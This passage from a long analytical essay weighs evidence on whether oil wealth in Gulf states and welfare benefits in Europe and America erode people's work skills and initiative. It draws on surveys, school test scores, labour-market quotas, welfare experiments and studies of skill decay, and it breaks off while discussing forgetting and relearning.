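For about thirty years scholars wrote about the rentier mentality but did little to test it. In *The rentier mentality, 30 years on*, Hertog (2020) compiled surveys from the Gulf monarchies, including an unpublished one on Saudi citizens' attitudes to work. Many respondents showed rentier attitudes when asked about their own lives, but a disproportionate share also said they favoured hard work, competition and a small state. Contrary to the theory's prediction of passivity, they were unusually interested in politics, though they also expressed great loyalty to their governments.

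Hertog suggests that Gulf governments have taught their citizens to admire business and patriotism in the abstract without much changing the incentives in their daily lives. People may instead be giving respectable answers to general questions. In either case, approval of hard work is not reliable evidence that someone works hard.

One question in the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs, comes close to directly testing Beblawi and Luciani's idea. Respondents choose whether hard work usually brings a better life in the long run or success is more a matter of luck and connections (Economic Research Forum, 2018). Someone with a rentier mentality should choose luck and connections. Arab countries as a whole scored above the world average for belief in hard work. Libya and Iraq, which depend heavily on oil, were among the highest, though years of conflict meant that neither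 state reliably met its citizens' needs.

By contrast, the Economic Research Forum found citizens of the Gulf monarchies about as favourable to markets as the world average, though Hertog's findings would suggest more enthusiasm. The two analyses may differ in the questions and countries they compare. Neither suggests that Gulf citizens are unusually hostile to work or competition.

Gallup found that 75 per cent of Saudis polled between 2013 and 2015 would choose a public-sector job and 19 per cent a private one. In *How Can Young Saudi Men Be Brought Into the Private Sector?*, Chatham House reports that researchers asked roughly 200 male undergraduates at Qassim University to choose between public and private posts with the same salary and benefits. Around three-quarters chose the public post, so higher pay cannot explain their choice.

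Job security may explain Gulf citizens' preference for government work better than laziness does. Gallup found that 71 per cent of Saudis associated stable jobs mostly with the public sector, while 55 per cent thought private firms offered more attractive salaries. A preference for state jobs is also common in Arab countries with little oil. According to The National's *Survey shows 70% of GCC youth prefer government jobs*, half of young people across the Middle East preferred government work, compared with 70 per cent in the Gulf.

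Custom also discourages private-sector work, much as it kept Veblen's gentlemen out of trade. The Saudi Ministry of Human Resources and Social Development (2024) describes families who like the idea of private-sector careers for their children but worry that such careers will hurt the children's marriage prospects, because they assume most other families strongly prefer the public sector. If many families privately feel the same way, they are all deferring to a prejudice that few of them hold.

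Martin objects to the concept of a rentier mentality, which he calls "more of a fable" than a result of observation. He complains that scholars apply it only to citizens and either ignore foreigners in the same offices or treat them as immune. Soemarwoto's master's thesis, *Looking Beyond the Rentier State Theory*, likewise argues that the theory revives the colonial stereotype of the "lazy native" in economic language.

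In 2018 Martin distributed a questionnaire at Kuwait University, two private universities and two banks, and received 414 responses. When asked outright whether they were lazy, 189 people said yes and 218 said no. Almost half of the respondents, 196, said they pretended to work at least some of the time. One wrote that it was hard to be motivated when doing the work let others be even lazier. Nobody mentioned low pay as a reason for making little effort.

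About 35 per cent of the respondents were foreigners, and they gave much the same answers as the Kuwaitis. Foreigners have no claim to a state job for life, so if they pretend to work as often as Kuwaitis do, the cause is probably something about the offices rather than citizenship. But Martin's sample was mostly middle class and not random. He also had no comparison group elsewhere, and office workers in other countries might admit to the same things. Martin concludes that his results fit a version of the rentier mentality that takes account of culture, so he disputes how scholars have used the idea more than the behaviour it describes.

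*Employment and Career Motivation in the Arab Gulf States* (Kropf and Ramady, 2015) collects eleven studies that suggest how such offices might affect people. New recruits often seem highly motivated at first, but rigid hierarchies and *wasta*, the use of personal connections, frequently destroy their motivation. A young official who sees the minister's nephew promoted over better colleagues may well stop trying. He would be judging his workplace accurately, and he might work hard in one that rewarded effort. Kropf and Ramady also report that many citizens do not understand what Gulf employers urgently need.

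### School results

School tests measure what people can do, so they are better evidence of competence than attendance records. In 2022 the OECD's PISA study tested 15-year-olds in mathematics in about eighty countries and economies. The United Arab Emirates scored 431, Qatar 414 and Saudi Arabia 389, against an OECD average of 472. Singapore, about as rich as Qatar, scored 575. In the 2019 round of TIMSS, an international test of younger pupils, the six Gulf monarchies' eighth-grade mathematics scores ranged from 394 in Saudi Arabia to 481 in Bahrain, on a scale centred on 500.

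Pupils in the Gulf do worse than their countries' wealth would suggest. In Qatar and the Emirates, citizens probably score below the national average, because the many children of foreign professionals raise it.

Jordan and Morocco are poorer than Saudi Arabia and have little oil, yet they scored lower in the same PISA round, at 361 and 365. If comfort were the main reason for Saudi Arabia's low score, Jordanian pupils should have done better than Saudi ones. Comfortable homes do not seem to prevent learning within countries either, since pupils from richer families generally score higher, although their parents also tend to be better educated.

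The age of the school systems probably matters more. In 1970 Oman had three modern schools, all for boys. Ennis reports that literacy there rose from 36.2 per cent in 1980 to 96 per cent in 2017. Many Omani teenagers have grandparents who never learned to read, and the country had to build a teaching profession within a generation. This rapid growth is also evidence against the simplest version of the argument that these states neglected education, because governments that did not need educated citizens still paid to educate them.

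Another explanation is that studying brings little reward. According to *A new social contract in the Gulf*, many pupils, particularly boys, drop out because they assume they can rely on a government job. In several Gulf countries girls do better than boys in mathematics, which is unusual internationally. Brothers and sisters grow up in the same comfort, so comfort cannot easily explain the gap. Boys could join the army or the police with poor marks, while educated women usually became teachers, which required a qualification. But most state schools are single-sex, so the girls may have had better teachers.

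In *Natural Resources, Education, and Economic Development* (2001), Thorvaldur Gylfason compared many countries and found that where natural resources made up a larger share of national wealth, governments spent less of national income on education and fewer children attended secondary school. He suggested that resource wealth makes governments and families overconfident, so they underrate education.

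Jean-Philippe Stijns replied in *Natural Resource Abundance and Human Capital Accumulation* (2006) that the result depends on how one measures resources. Suppose two countries each have $10,000 of land and minerals per person. The first also has $90,000 per person in buildings, machines and other wealth, while the second has $10,000. Resources make up 10 per cent of wealth in the first country and 50 per cent in the second. The second country will probably also have less schooling because it is poorer, so a high resource share can go with low schooling even when both countries have the same amount of resources. When Stijns measured mineral wealth per person instead, countries with more of it tended to have more schooling.

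Stijns's finding casts doubt on a general link between oil and poor education. But both economists relied largely on enrolment and years of schooling, which don't measure how much students learn. His result is therefore compatible with the low test scores in the Gulf.

### Quotas, women and young outsiders

If decades of provision had deeply damaged Gulf citizens' ability or willingness to work, they ought to have responded slowly when governments changed the rules. Saudi Arabia has changed several of these rules since 2011.

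In 2011 Saudi Arabia introduced Nitaqat, a quota system that requires a minimum share of each private firm's workforce to be Saudi, from 19 to 100 per cent depending on the industry, according to Gallup. Firms that miss their quota have trouble getting visas for foreign workers. Jennifer Peck, in *Can Hiring Quotas Work?* (2017), estimated that the programme put an extra 63,000 Saudis into private jobs in its first sixteen months but caused about 11,000 firms to close.

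Some of the new jobs were fictitious. A firm can meet its quota by paying a Saudi to stay at home. Hertog, in *Can We Saudize the Labor Market without Damaging the Private Sector?*, concludes that many of the jobs appear to be unproductive "or not even real". Quotas can therefore raise employment figures without giving anyone practice at work.

More recent figures are encouraging. AGSI, a research institute in Washington that studies the Gulf, reports that the number of employed Saudis rose by 690,000, or about 20 per cent, to 4.1 million between the end of 2021 and the third quarter of 2025. The working-age population grew by 3.2 per cent a year over the same period. (AGSI's total is well below Hertog's estimate for 2020, presumably because the two count public employees differently.) The number of Saudis who found private jobs during the last phase of Nitaqat far exceeded the target of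 340,000. Strong economic growth helped, and AGSI expects the same target to be harder to meet over the next three years.

KAPSARC, a research centre in Riyadh, notes that Saudi women's participation in the labour force more than doubled, from less than a fifth in 2017 to more than a third by 2022. Over the same period the government let women drive, relaxed the segregation of workplaces and banned employers from discriminating by sex. These women had grown up on the same oil money as their brothers, and most had a father or husband to support them, yet hundreds of thousands went to work once it became easier.

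An experiment in Riyadh shows how much other people's opinions had mattered. In *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked about 500 young married men whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. The great majority said yes, but they underestimated how many of the other men in the room agreed. The researchers then told a randomly chosen half the true figure. Of the men who were told, 32 per cent signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23 per cent of the rest. A few months later, the wives of the men who were told were also more likely to have applied for a job outside the home.

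Need had also grown, which complicates the comparison. Saudi Arabia introduced a 5 per cent sales tax in 2018, then tripled it in 2020 and abolished a monthly allowance for public employees. Hertog calculates that the 2020 measures could cost Saudi households 100 to 120 billion riyals a year, out of total wages of less than 700 billion. Some women must have taken jobs because their families were poorer. But women's participation was already rising before those cuts, and the women who took jobs were able to do them, whether they worked from need or by choice.

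Men's ideas about suitable work have shifted too. Zawya's *For young Saudis a good job is the key to the future* reports that many young Saudis now accept jobs they might once have considered beneath them. Saudis did much of this work, including farming, handicrafts and manual labour, until foreigners replaced them after the oil boom. Contempt for such jobs spread over about a generation and seems to be fading within another generation.

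Young citizens in Bahrain, Oman and Saudi Arabia are no longer almost guaranteed a government job, as their parents were, Hertog (2023) explains in *The end of the old social contract in the Gulf*. In Oman, Ennis reports, 67 per cent of people looking for their first job take three years or more to find one.

This does not prove that a provided-for generation cannot cope, because these people have to compete with migrants who will accept much lower wages, and a capable Omani might refuse a job that does not pay enough to live on in Oman. They have also shown some initiative. Jobs were among the most prominent demands in the Omani protests of 2011. In *When rentier patronage breaks down*, Hertog (2025) describes citizens shut out of government employment as a new social class, and finds that labour organisations representing them have begun to show solidarity with migrant workers. It is harder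 to say how many of the protesters wanted demanding work and how many wanted the easy posts their parents had.

### Norway and Nauru

Norway is the usual example of a country that oil did not spoil. When drillers found a large field in the North Sea in 1969, Norway already had an industrial economy, an experienced civil service and a population used to paying taxes. The government later put its oil revenue into a fund, which was worth more than 20 trillion kroner by late 2025, or roughly $350,000 per resident. Under its current rule, the government aims to spend about 3 per cent of the fund a year through the ordinary budget. Norwegians get good public services from this money but no direct payments, so most still need to work for a living.

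Norway is therefore better evidence about how to manage oil money than about how people live without needing to work. Some Norwegians think even this indirect provision has made the country complacent. The economist Martin Bech Holte argued this in a 2025 bestseller whose title means "The Country That Became Too Rich", citing high sick leave and wasteful public spending. Norway's PISA score in mathematics also fell from 501 in 2018 to 468 in 2022, but scores fell in many countries without oil over the same period, which included the pandemic.

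Nauru, a Pacific island with about 10,000 people, is the usual cautionary example. After independence in 1968, its exports of phosphate, a fertiliser, gave it one of the highest average incomes in the world. Nauruans paid no income tax, many worked for the government, and foreign labourers did most of the mining. Successive governments wasted much of the trust fund meant to replace the phosphate income, and put money into a London musical about Leonardo da Vinci that soon closed. By about 2000 the main deposits were nearly exhausted and the state was close to bankruptcy. From 2001 Australia paid Nauru to hold asylum seekers.

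Comfort may have made Nauru's leaders careless, but a country with the population of a small town also has few people to choose a finance minister from, and Nauru had been independent for only a few years when the money peaked. Mining had stripped most of the interior down to bare limestone, so Nauruans could not have gone back to growing food there even if they remembered how.

Because these cases differ so much, researchers have turned to comparing many countries. Farzanegan, for example, used data from 76 countries and concluded that oil revenue makes people less patient by weakening government. If so, people might be less willing to spend years learning a skill. But bad government may also make a country depend on oil by keeping other industries from developing.

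Smith and Waldner find this problem throughout research on the "resource curse", the theory that oil damages the countries that have it. They concentrate on the claim that oil prevents democracy, but their criticism of the methods also applies to studies of work and skill. They argue that very few studies can credibly separate the effects of oil from its causes, and that better measures of oil wealth have invalidated much of the earliest work. If a political curse exists, they think it is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula.

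They also suspect survivorship bias among the small states on the peninsula's eastern shore. Without oil and foreign protection, a sheikhdom such as Qatar might have become a province of a larger neighbour, and it would not appear in the data as a separate country. The surviving states already had much in common before the oil money came. Early scholars of the region noted that they had tribal societies, no class of large landlords and hardly any government machinery until the middle of the twentieth century. When the money arrived, their rulers had to create ministries almost from nothing and staff them with people who had barely been to school, so some of the idleness and confusion in Gulf offices may come from how those ministries were set up.

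## Welfare dependency: the claim and the evidence

Gulf governments support most of their citizens through jobs. Welfare states in Europe and North America mainly support people who earn little or nothing, and critics have complained for centuries that this makes people dependent. They may mean that people work less because they are receiving benefits, that a period on benefits makes people less likely to support themselves afterwards, or that children claim benefits because their parents did.

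Any of these claims can be true when the others are false. A bookkeeper who lives on benefits until her son starts school, then returns to bookkeeping, has worked less because of the benefits. But she supports herself afterwards, and her son may never claim benefits. A loss of competence would be more likely to show in people who want to work after years on benefits and find they can't, or in children who never learn a trade.

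### Tocqueville and the English Poor Law

Tocqueville visited England, the richest country in Europe, and was puzzled that about a sixth of its people lived on poor relief. In his 1835 *Memoir on Pauperism*, he argued that people work either because they have to or because they want to live better, and that most will work only if they have to. English law removed that need by giving the poor a right to relief. He concluded that permanent legal charity "creates an idle and lazy class" (quoted in Philanthropy Roundtable's *The Forgotten Tocqueville*). Stuart Russell's worry about AI rests on a similar premise, that people learn difficult things mostly because they have to.

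Parish officials could demand work in return for relief, but Tocqueville expected them to invent useless tasks or, as he thought was usual in England, to pay people without asking for any work. He also noticed a cause of idleness unrelated to comfort. Each parish had to support only its own poor, so a labourer who left home to look for work risked losing his claim to relief.

English critics concentrated on parishes that topped up low wages. In 1795 magistrates at Speenhamland in Berkshire drew up a scale that guaranteed each family an income based on the price of bread and the number of children. Where a parish applied such a scale strictly, a labourer who earned another shilling lost a shilling of relief. A royal commission reported in 1834 that the system had made labourers idle and improvident. Parliament then passed a new Poor Law that aimed to restrict help for able-bodied people to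 workhouses, where conditions were meant to be worse than those of the poorest independent labourer.

The commissioners had sent parishes a long questionnaire, but they relied more on anecdotes than on the replies. In *The Myth of the Old Poor Law* (1963), the economic historian Mark Blaug argued that they had mistaken relief, a result of rural poverty, for its cause. Grain farmers in southern England needed many workers at harvest and few in winter, and relief fed the labourers and their families in between. Labourers who received relief in winter and worked the harvest in summer had not lost the ability or the will to work.

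### *Losing Ground* and the reform of 1996

The American debate about dependency was mostly about Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), which began in 1935 and paid cash mainly to single mothers. In *Losing Ground* (1984), the political scientist Charles Murray argued that the expansion of welfare in the 1960s had hurt the poor by changing their incentives. He invented a young couple, Harold and Phyllis, who are expecting a baby and have few prospects. In 1960 their best choice is to marry, with Harold keeping a dull job in a laundry. By 1970 they do better if they live together unmarried, with Phyllis on AFDC and Harold working now and then.

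Murray gives the couple the same characters in both years, so Harold is no less capable in 1970 than in 1960, and he would presumably go back to the laundry if the rules changed back. Murray did think the harm could go deeper, because poor people who worked steadily would lose the respect that had set them apart from neighbours who didn't. As a remedy, he proposed abolishing nearly all federal income support for people of working age.

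The timing does not fit Murray's account well. David Ellwood and Lawrence Summers pointed out in 1986 that the real value of AFDC payments had fallen since the early 1970s, while the share of children living with single mothers kept rising. Between 1972 and 1980 the number of black children in such families grew by nearly 20 per cent, but the number on AFDC fell by about 5 per cent. If welfare had been the main reason couples did not marry, the two numbers should have risen together.

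Congress nevertheless accepted much of Murray's diagnosis. In 1996 it replaced AFDC with Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), under which nobody had a legal right to cash, most parents had to work or prepare for work, and federal support had a lifetime limit of five years. *Welfare Reform and the Intergenerational Transmission of Dependence* (Hartley, Lamarche and Ziliak, 2021) reports that the number of recipients had fallen by 67 per cent by 2012. Single mothers worked and earned more, partly because of the reform and partly because the economy was booming and the government had increased a tax credit for low-paid parents. Many of these women had evidently been able to work all along. But the poorer half of single mothers lost more in benefits than they gained in wages, so their total income fell.

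In *A Genealogy of Dependency* (1994), the philosopher Nancy Fraser and the historian Linda Gordon object to the word "dependency" itself. They explain that it once meant living under someone else's authority, which was true of most people in pre-industrial England and carried little shame. In the nineteenth century, working men won political rights and began to count as independent, although they relied on employers for their living. The word then described only paupers, slaves, colonial subjects and housewives. By the late twentieth century it suggested a defect of character, much like dependence on drugs.

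One of their examples is Clarence Thomas, who complained in 1980, before he joined the Supreme Court, that his sister got angry when her welfare cheque came late. Reporters later learned that she had been looking after an aunt who had had a stroke. Nursing a sick relative takes skill and initiative, but it would not appear in any count of paid hours. Fraser and Gordon's history cannot show whether benefits make people less able, but it helps to explain why so many people assume that those who receive benefits cannot cope.

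### Keeping 20 cents of each dollar

Suppose that a claimant loses 60 cents of benefit for each extra dollar she earns and also pays 20 cents of tax on it. She keeps

$1.00 − $0.60 − $0.20 = $0.20.

If she takes a job for 20 hours a week at $15 an hour, she earns $300 but is only $60 better off, or $3 an hour. If the bus and a childminder cost her $50 a week, she works 20 hours for $10. She may well turn the job down even if she would be excellent at it.

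Rates as high as this often arise by accident, because separate programmes for food, housing and cash each reduce their benefits when a person earns an extra dollar. Other benefits stop altogether at a limit. In Norway in 2010, people who could earn more than about $1,000 a month did not qualify for disability insurance, so a claimant near the limit had a good reason not to find out how much work he could do.

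Lowering the withdrawal rate creates a different problem. If a family with no earnings receives $9,000 a year and loses 60 cents per dollar earned, the benefit runs out when it earns

$9,000 ÷ 0.60 = $15,000.

If the benefit falls by 30 cents for each dollar earned, it runs out at $30,000. The poorest families now have more reason to work, but families earning between $15,000 and $30,000 have become claimants and keep less of each extra dollar than before. Anyone who measures dependency by counting claimants would conclude that it had increased.

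Robert Moffitt concluded in a 1992 review of the American research that AFDC reduced work among single mothers, but not by enough to explain why so many of them were poor. Work has also generally fallen by a small or moderate amount in trials of unconditional cash, which is not withdrawn as earnings rise.

In the 1990s, Canada's Self-Sufficiency Project tested what long-term welfare claimants would do if work paid better. It offered a random half of a group of single parents, all on welfare for at least a year, a generous wage supplement for up to three years if they found full-time work within twelve months. A little over a year into the experiment, about 29 per cent of those with the offer were working full time, compared with about 14 per cent of the others. At least one in seven of these parents could therefore hold a full-time job but would not have had one without the supplement. The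 gap closed after the payments ended, partly because more parents in the comparison group had found jobs by then. Nearly two-thirds of those with the offer never used it, and the experiment cannot show how many of them tried to find work and failed.

### How long people stay on welfare

In the 1980s some Americans described welfare as brief help in a crisis and others as a way of life, and both groups had statistics to support them. The economists Mary Jo Bane and David Ellwood showed how this was possible by following families in a long-running national survey. *Welfare Spell Dynamics*, published by the US Department of Health and Human Services, contains some of their estimates of the total time people would spend on Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC) over their lives, including any later returns to the programme.

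| Total years on AFDC | New recipients | People on AFDC at a given time |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 36.5% | 8.5% |
| 3–4 | 18.6% | 10.4% |
| 5–7 | 16.0% | 15.1% |
| 8 or more | 29.0% | 66.0% |

More than half of the people who ever went on AFDC spent less than five years on it in total, yet two-thirds of those on it at any moment were there for eight years or more. The figures differ because people who stay longer are more likely to be on the rolls at any given time. Suppose ten people in a town go on welfare each January, nine for one year and one for nine years. After a decade, the rolls contain nine short-term claimants, who all arrived this January, and nine long-term claimants, one from each of the last nine Januaries. Half of the current claimants are long-term, although only one in ten of the people who ever claim is.

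Most new recipients did not go on to spend their lives on welfare, but most of the money goes to people who stay for years. Current claimants are therefore the group to study to find out where the money goes, while finding out whether going on welfare usually leads to a life on it requires looking at new recipients.

Measuring single periods on welfare understates the total time people spent on it. About half of all periods on AFDC lasted two years or less, but many people left and came back, so only about a third of new recipients spent two years or less on it in total. A mother who leaves welfare for a job in a shop and returns when the shop closes has shown that she can work, but she may not be able to count on having a job.

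Those who stayed on welfare longest had poorer prospects from the start. According to HHS, 63 per cent of new recipients with less than nine years of schooling could expect to spend at least five years on AFDC, compared with 24 per cent of those who had finished high school. Women with no recent work experience and mothers of babies also stayed longer than other women. A study that compared long-term claimants with everyone else would therefore find the long-term claimants less skilled even if welfare had not reduced anyone's skills.

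### Whether time on benefits makes people less able

The longer people have been on welfare, the less likely they are to leave in the next year. This can happen even if nobody loses ability or confidence, because those with the best chances of leaving tend to leave first. Suppose that 50 of 100 new claimants each have a 50 per cent chance of leaving in any year, and the other 50 each have a 10 per cent chance. In the first year 30 people leave, 25 of them from the first group. About 24 per cent of the remaining 70 leave in the second year, and about 19 per cent of the rest leave in the third.

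In *A Non-Experimental Analysis of "True" State Dependence in Monthly Welfare Participation Sequences*, Chay, Hoynes and Hyslop distinguish this kind of sorting from "true" state dependence, in which being on welfare itself makes a person more likely to be on it later. *How Important is Welfare Dependence?* looked for a similar effect in six years of monthly records on single mothers in Seattle and Denver. The women were in the comparison group of the cities' negative income tax experiment, so the ordinary welfare rules applied to them. The records gave no strong evidence that spending longer on AFDC made the women less likely to leave it.

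Reforms that take benefits away provide a more direct test. In 1993 the Dutch government tightened its disability insurance, which had grown until about 12 per cent of eligible people were on it. Doctors re-examined claimants who had been under 45 that August and applied the stricter rules, while older claimants were eventually allowed to keep the old ones. Claimants just below and just above the age limit were otherwise much alike, so any sharp difference between them is probably due to the reform. Dahl and Gielen (2020), in *Intergenerational Spillovers in Disability Insurance*, made this comparison among claimants who were parents.

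The parents had been on disability benefits for seven and a half years on average. Those subject to the new rules lost an average of about €1,300 a year and replaced more than 60 per cent of it by earning more. At first, other benefits replaced another 30 per cent. If years of provision had left these people unable to work, they could not have made up so much of the loss in wages. But the Dutch system pays for partial disability, so some of them already had part-time jobs and had stayed in practice. The reform also cut benefits most for those whom doctors judged fit to do more, and their extra earnings shrank over time.

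The 1996 American welfare reform required people who had received disability benefits as children to qualify again under adult rules at 18. In *Does Welfare Inhibit Success?* (2016), Manasi Deshpande compared people who turned 18 just before the change, few of whom were reviewed, with those who turned 18 just after it. Those who lost their benefits earned only about $4,400 a year and made up about a third of the lost income. Deshpande and Michael Mueller-Smith later found that losing the benefits increased criminal charges by about 20 per cent over two decades, mostly for crimes that bring in money, such as theft.

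Deshpande's results suggest that taking benefits away does not necessarily make people self-supporting. They are weaker evidence that growing up on benefits had left these young people helpless, because the young people had qualified through a disability, usually in a poor family, and Deshpande did not compare them with similar children who had never received benefits. Many of these American teenagers had never had a job, whereas the Dutch parents had worked before they went on disability insurance.

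### When parents and children both claim

Children whose parents received welfare are more likely to receive it themselves. This may be because they learned from their parents to rely on it. But poverty and illness also run in families, and a daughter who inherits her father's bad back might need the same benefit even if he had never claimed it.

Dahl, Kostøl and Mogstad (2014), in *Family Welfare Cultures*, separated these explanations by using Norway's system of disability appeals. People whose applications fail can appeal to a court in Oslo, which assigns each case to a judge in rotation, without regard to its content. The judges never meet the applicants. A judge near the strict end allowed about 9 per cent of appeals, while one near the lenient end allowed about 22 per cent. Which judge a parent gets is unrelated to the family's health or income, so if it affects the children, the benefit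 must be the cause.

The sample covers 14,722 pairs of parents and children and 79 judges. If a judge was 10 percentage points more lenient, the parent's chance of winning rose by about 8.7 points, and the child's chance of being on disability insurance five years later rose by about 0.52 points. The effect of a parent's success on the child is therefore

0.52 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 0.06, or 6 percentage points.

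After ten years the effect had grown to 12 points. This is a large increase, since only about 3 per cent of these children would have gone on disability insurance if their parent had lost. Most of the children still never claimed. A parent's success also made the children about 14 points less likely to be in work five years later, although that estimate is much less precise.

The children were at least 18 when the judge decided, and 25 on average, so the parent's benefit cannot have harmed their upbringing. They did not simply learn how to apply either, because every parent in the study had applied and appealed, whether or not they won. Dahl and colleagues found that children tended to report the same type of medical problem as the parent, and they think the children may have become more hopeful about getting benefits or less ashamed of claiming them. Either would be a change in attitude,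 and perhaps in initiative, rather than a loss of skill. The same may not happen in other families, because the study covers only parents whose cases were so borderline that the outcome depended on the judge.

The Dutch reform gives some evidence about children who were still growing up. Dahl and Gielen followed 116,356 children of disability claimants, who were nearly 16 on average at the time of the reform. By 2014, those whose parents had faced the stricter rules were 1.1 percentage points less likely to have ever been on disability insurance (the average was about 10 per cent) and had earned about 2 per cent more. They also spent 0.12 years longer in education and were 15 per cent less likely to have been arrested for a serious crime. These are averages over all families under the stricter rules, including many whose benefits did not change, so the effect on the families that lost money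 must have been larger.

Schooling is a closer measure of competence than benefit use, so this is some of the best evidence that provision for parents can reduce what their children learn. The children may have learned about work from seeing a parent return to it, their home life may have improved, or they may have studied harder because they had seen the government take a benefit away and decided not to count on it. Extra money doesn't explain the result, because the families' total income hardly changed at first and later fell.

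In the United States, Hartley and colleagues studied up to 2,961 daughters from the national survey that Bane and Ellwood had used. To isolate the effect of a mother's welfare use, they used changes in her state's maximum AFDC payment while her daughter was aged 12 to 18. A higher payment draws more mothers onto welfare but should not otherwise affect whether their daughters claim it years later. They estimated that a mother's use of AFDC made her daughter at least 25 percentage points more likely to use it as an adult, and that this effect fell by at least half after the welfare reforms of the 1990s.

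But the reform did not make the daughters more self-supporting. When Hartley and colleagues also counted food stamps and disability benefits, the link between mothers' and daughters' benefit use was as strong as before. The daughters of welfare mothers also did no better in education or earnings. Mothers may have told their daughters that TANF was no longer worth the trouble but that food stamps were.

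One of the estimates suggests that the method exaggerates effects. In that estimate, a mother's welfare use raised her daughter's chance of having a baby as a teenager by 72 percentage points, so at least 72 per cent of the affected daughters would have become teenage mothers. This is hard to believe, and changes in state benefits may have been linked with something else that affected girls' lives. An earlier study that also used differences in state benefits concluded that most of the link between mothers' and daughters' welfare use was not causal.

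The same economists have since studied sons as well. In *Childhood Welfare Exposure and Economic Outcomes for Adult Daughters and Sons*, Hartley, Lamarche and Ziliak (2025) estimate that more years on welfare in childhood reduced the later earnings of daughters, particularly low-paid ones, but find no evidence that it reduced the earnings of sons. Hourly wages, a rough indication of skill, were modestly lower for both, but only daughters worked fewer hours. Brothers and sisters grow up in the same home, so if welfare simply taught children not to work, it should have reduced the sons' hours too. Daughters were more likely to become single parents, who could claim cash benefits and had less time for a job.

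### When support helps children learn

Other research has found that support for families helped their children. Between 1911 and 1935 most American states introduced mothers' pensions, cash payments to poor mothers who were usually widows. In *The Long-Run Impact of Cash Transfers to Poor Families* (2016), Anna Aizer and colleagues compared the sons of mothers who received the pension with the sons of mothers who applied and were turned down. The recipients' sons lived about a year longer, got about a third of a year more schooling and had higher incomes as young men.

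Officials often rejected a mother because she had savings or relatives who could help, so the boys without a pension tended to come from slightly better-off homes. This difference probably makes the pensions look less helpful than they were.

Martha Bailey and colleagues studied food stamps, which the US government introduced county by county between 1961 and 1975. *Is the Social Safety Net a Long-Term Investment?* (2024) uses census and social security records on 17.5 million people to compare children who were under five when the programme reached their county with those who were older. Among children whose families used food stamps, having them throughout early childhood raised an adult index of education and skilled work by 6 per cent of a standard deviation, a small gain that would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. An index of economic self-sufficiency rose by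 half as much, though it would be expected to fall if growing up with food stamps had taught people to depend on the state.

The most rigorous recent trial, Baby's First Years, has had disappointing results. It randomly assigned 1,000 low-income American mothers to receive either $333 or $20 a month, starting soon after their babies were born. After a year, recordings of the babies' brain activity suggested a possible benefit from the larger sum. But at age four, children in the $333 group did no better or worse in language, self-control or behaviour, and the difference in brain activity had gone. The trial therefore does not support the idea that cash for parents holds children back.

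Benefits that become clear only at age thirty might not show at age four, and both groups received other government aid during the pandemic. Food and cash may also have made more difference to poor children in the 1920s and 1960s, when more of them were going hungry and fewer could see a doctor.

These results seem to conflict with the Dutch ones, where children did better after their parents' benefits were cut, but the changes at home were different. A widow with a pension could feed her sons better and keep them in school when they might otherwise have had to work. The Dutch parents replaced most of the lost benefit by working, so household income stayed about the same and the children had a working parent. Support seems to help children learn when it supplies something they lack, and it may discourage them when it mainly replaces a parent's job.

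### Work requirements

If claimants are able to work but choose not to, making benefits conditional on work ought to get many of them into jobs. American states tested this in the 1990s, when researchers randomly assigned tens of thousands of welfare recipients to ordinary welfare or to one of eleven compulsory welfare-to-work programmes. Nearly all the programmes raised employment or earnings in the first few years, but most of the gains had shrunk by the fifth year, largely because people in the comparison group had also found work without being required to. Participants' incomes hardly changed, because they lost about as much in benefits as they gained in wages.

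The programme in Portland, Oregon, had some of the largest and most lasting effects. Its staff encouraged people to hold out for a decent job and offered some of them short courses first, so its success may be due as much to the help as to the requirement.

Arkansas tried a work requirement with much less help. In June 2018 it began requiring adults aged 30 to 49 on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to report 80 hours a month of work, study or volunteering unless they were exempt. About 18,000 people lost their insurance before a federal judge stopped the policy in March 2019. Benjamin Sommers and colleagues surveyed people in Arkansas and three other states for *Medicaid Work Requirements* (2019) and found no significant change in employment.

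The rule had little chance of raising employment, because more than 95 per cent of the people it covered already met the requirement or should have been exempt. Many of these people lost their insurance anyway because they had not reported their hours. A third had not heard of the policy, and at first people could report only through a website that closed at nine every night.

Food stamps have a similar rule for adults without children, who can get only three months of help in three years unless they work or train for about 20 hours a week. *Employed in a SNAP?* (Gray et al., 2023) used Virginia's records to compare people just below the age at which the rule stopped applying with people just above it. The requirement reduced the number receiving food stamps by 53 per cent but had no detectable effect on employment. Homeless people were especially likely to lose the benefit. Some of those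 who lost it may have been unable to find or keep a job, but wage records cannot show whether years of benefits were the reason.

A federal law passed in July 2025 extends these requirements to many more people. The food stamp rule now also covers people aged 55 to 64 and parents whose youngest child is at least 14. States must also impose an 80-hour rule, with exemptions, on adults covered by the expansion of Medicaid, in most cases by January 2027. The Congressional Budget Office forecast in 2025 that the Medicaid rule would leave about five million more people uninsured by 2034. If the rule works as it did in Arkansas, many of them will be people who already work.

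## What happens to skills that are not used

Someone who comes off benefits and fails at a job may have forgotten how to do it, may never have learned, or may be able to do it but wait to be told to start. Wage records look the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. A joiner who has not cut a dovetail for ten years needs practice. His grandson, who never learned, needs a teacher, and there may not be one. A joiner who still has the skill but no longer looks for work needs a reason to start.

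When a skill disappears over several generations, it is mostly because people fail to learn it, rather than because they forget it. Manchu took two centuries to die out among the bannermen, so few of them can have forgotten it in the ordinary sense. Each generation learned less of the language than its parents had.

### Forgetting and relearning

In a 1998 review of 53 articles, the psychologist Winfred Arthur and colleagues found that people who had gone more than a year without practice performed about 1.4 standard deviations worse than at the end of their training, which would put the average trainee below about 92 per cent of newly trained people. Physical skills lasted better than mental ones.

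In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues asked sixteen airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator without its usual automation. The pilots rarely flew by hand, but most could still control the aircraft and scan the instruments well. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were, deciding what to do next and noticing that an instrument had failed.

Relearning is usually faster than learning for the first time. The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus showed this in 1885 by memorising lists of nonsense syllables and relearning them later. He measured the share of the original time that he saved. If a list took 1,000 seconds to learn and 790 seconds to relearn, the saving was

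(1,000 − 790) ÷ 1,000 = 21 per cent,

which is about what he saved after a month.

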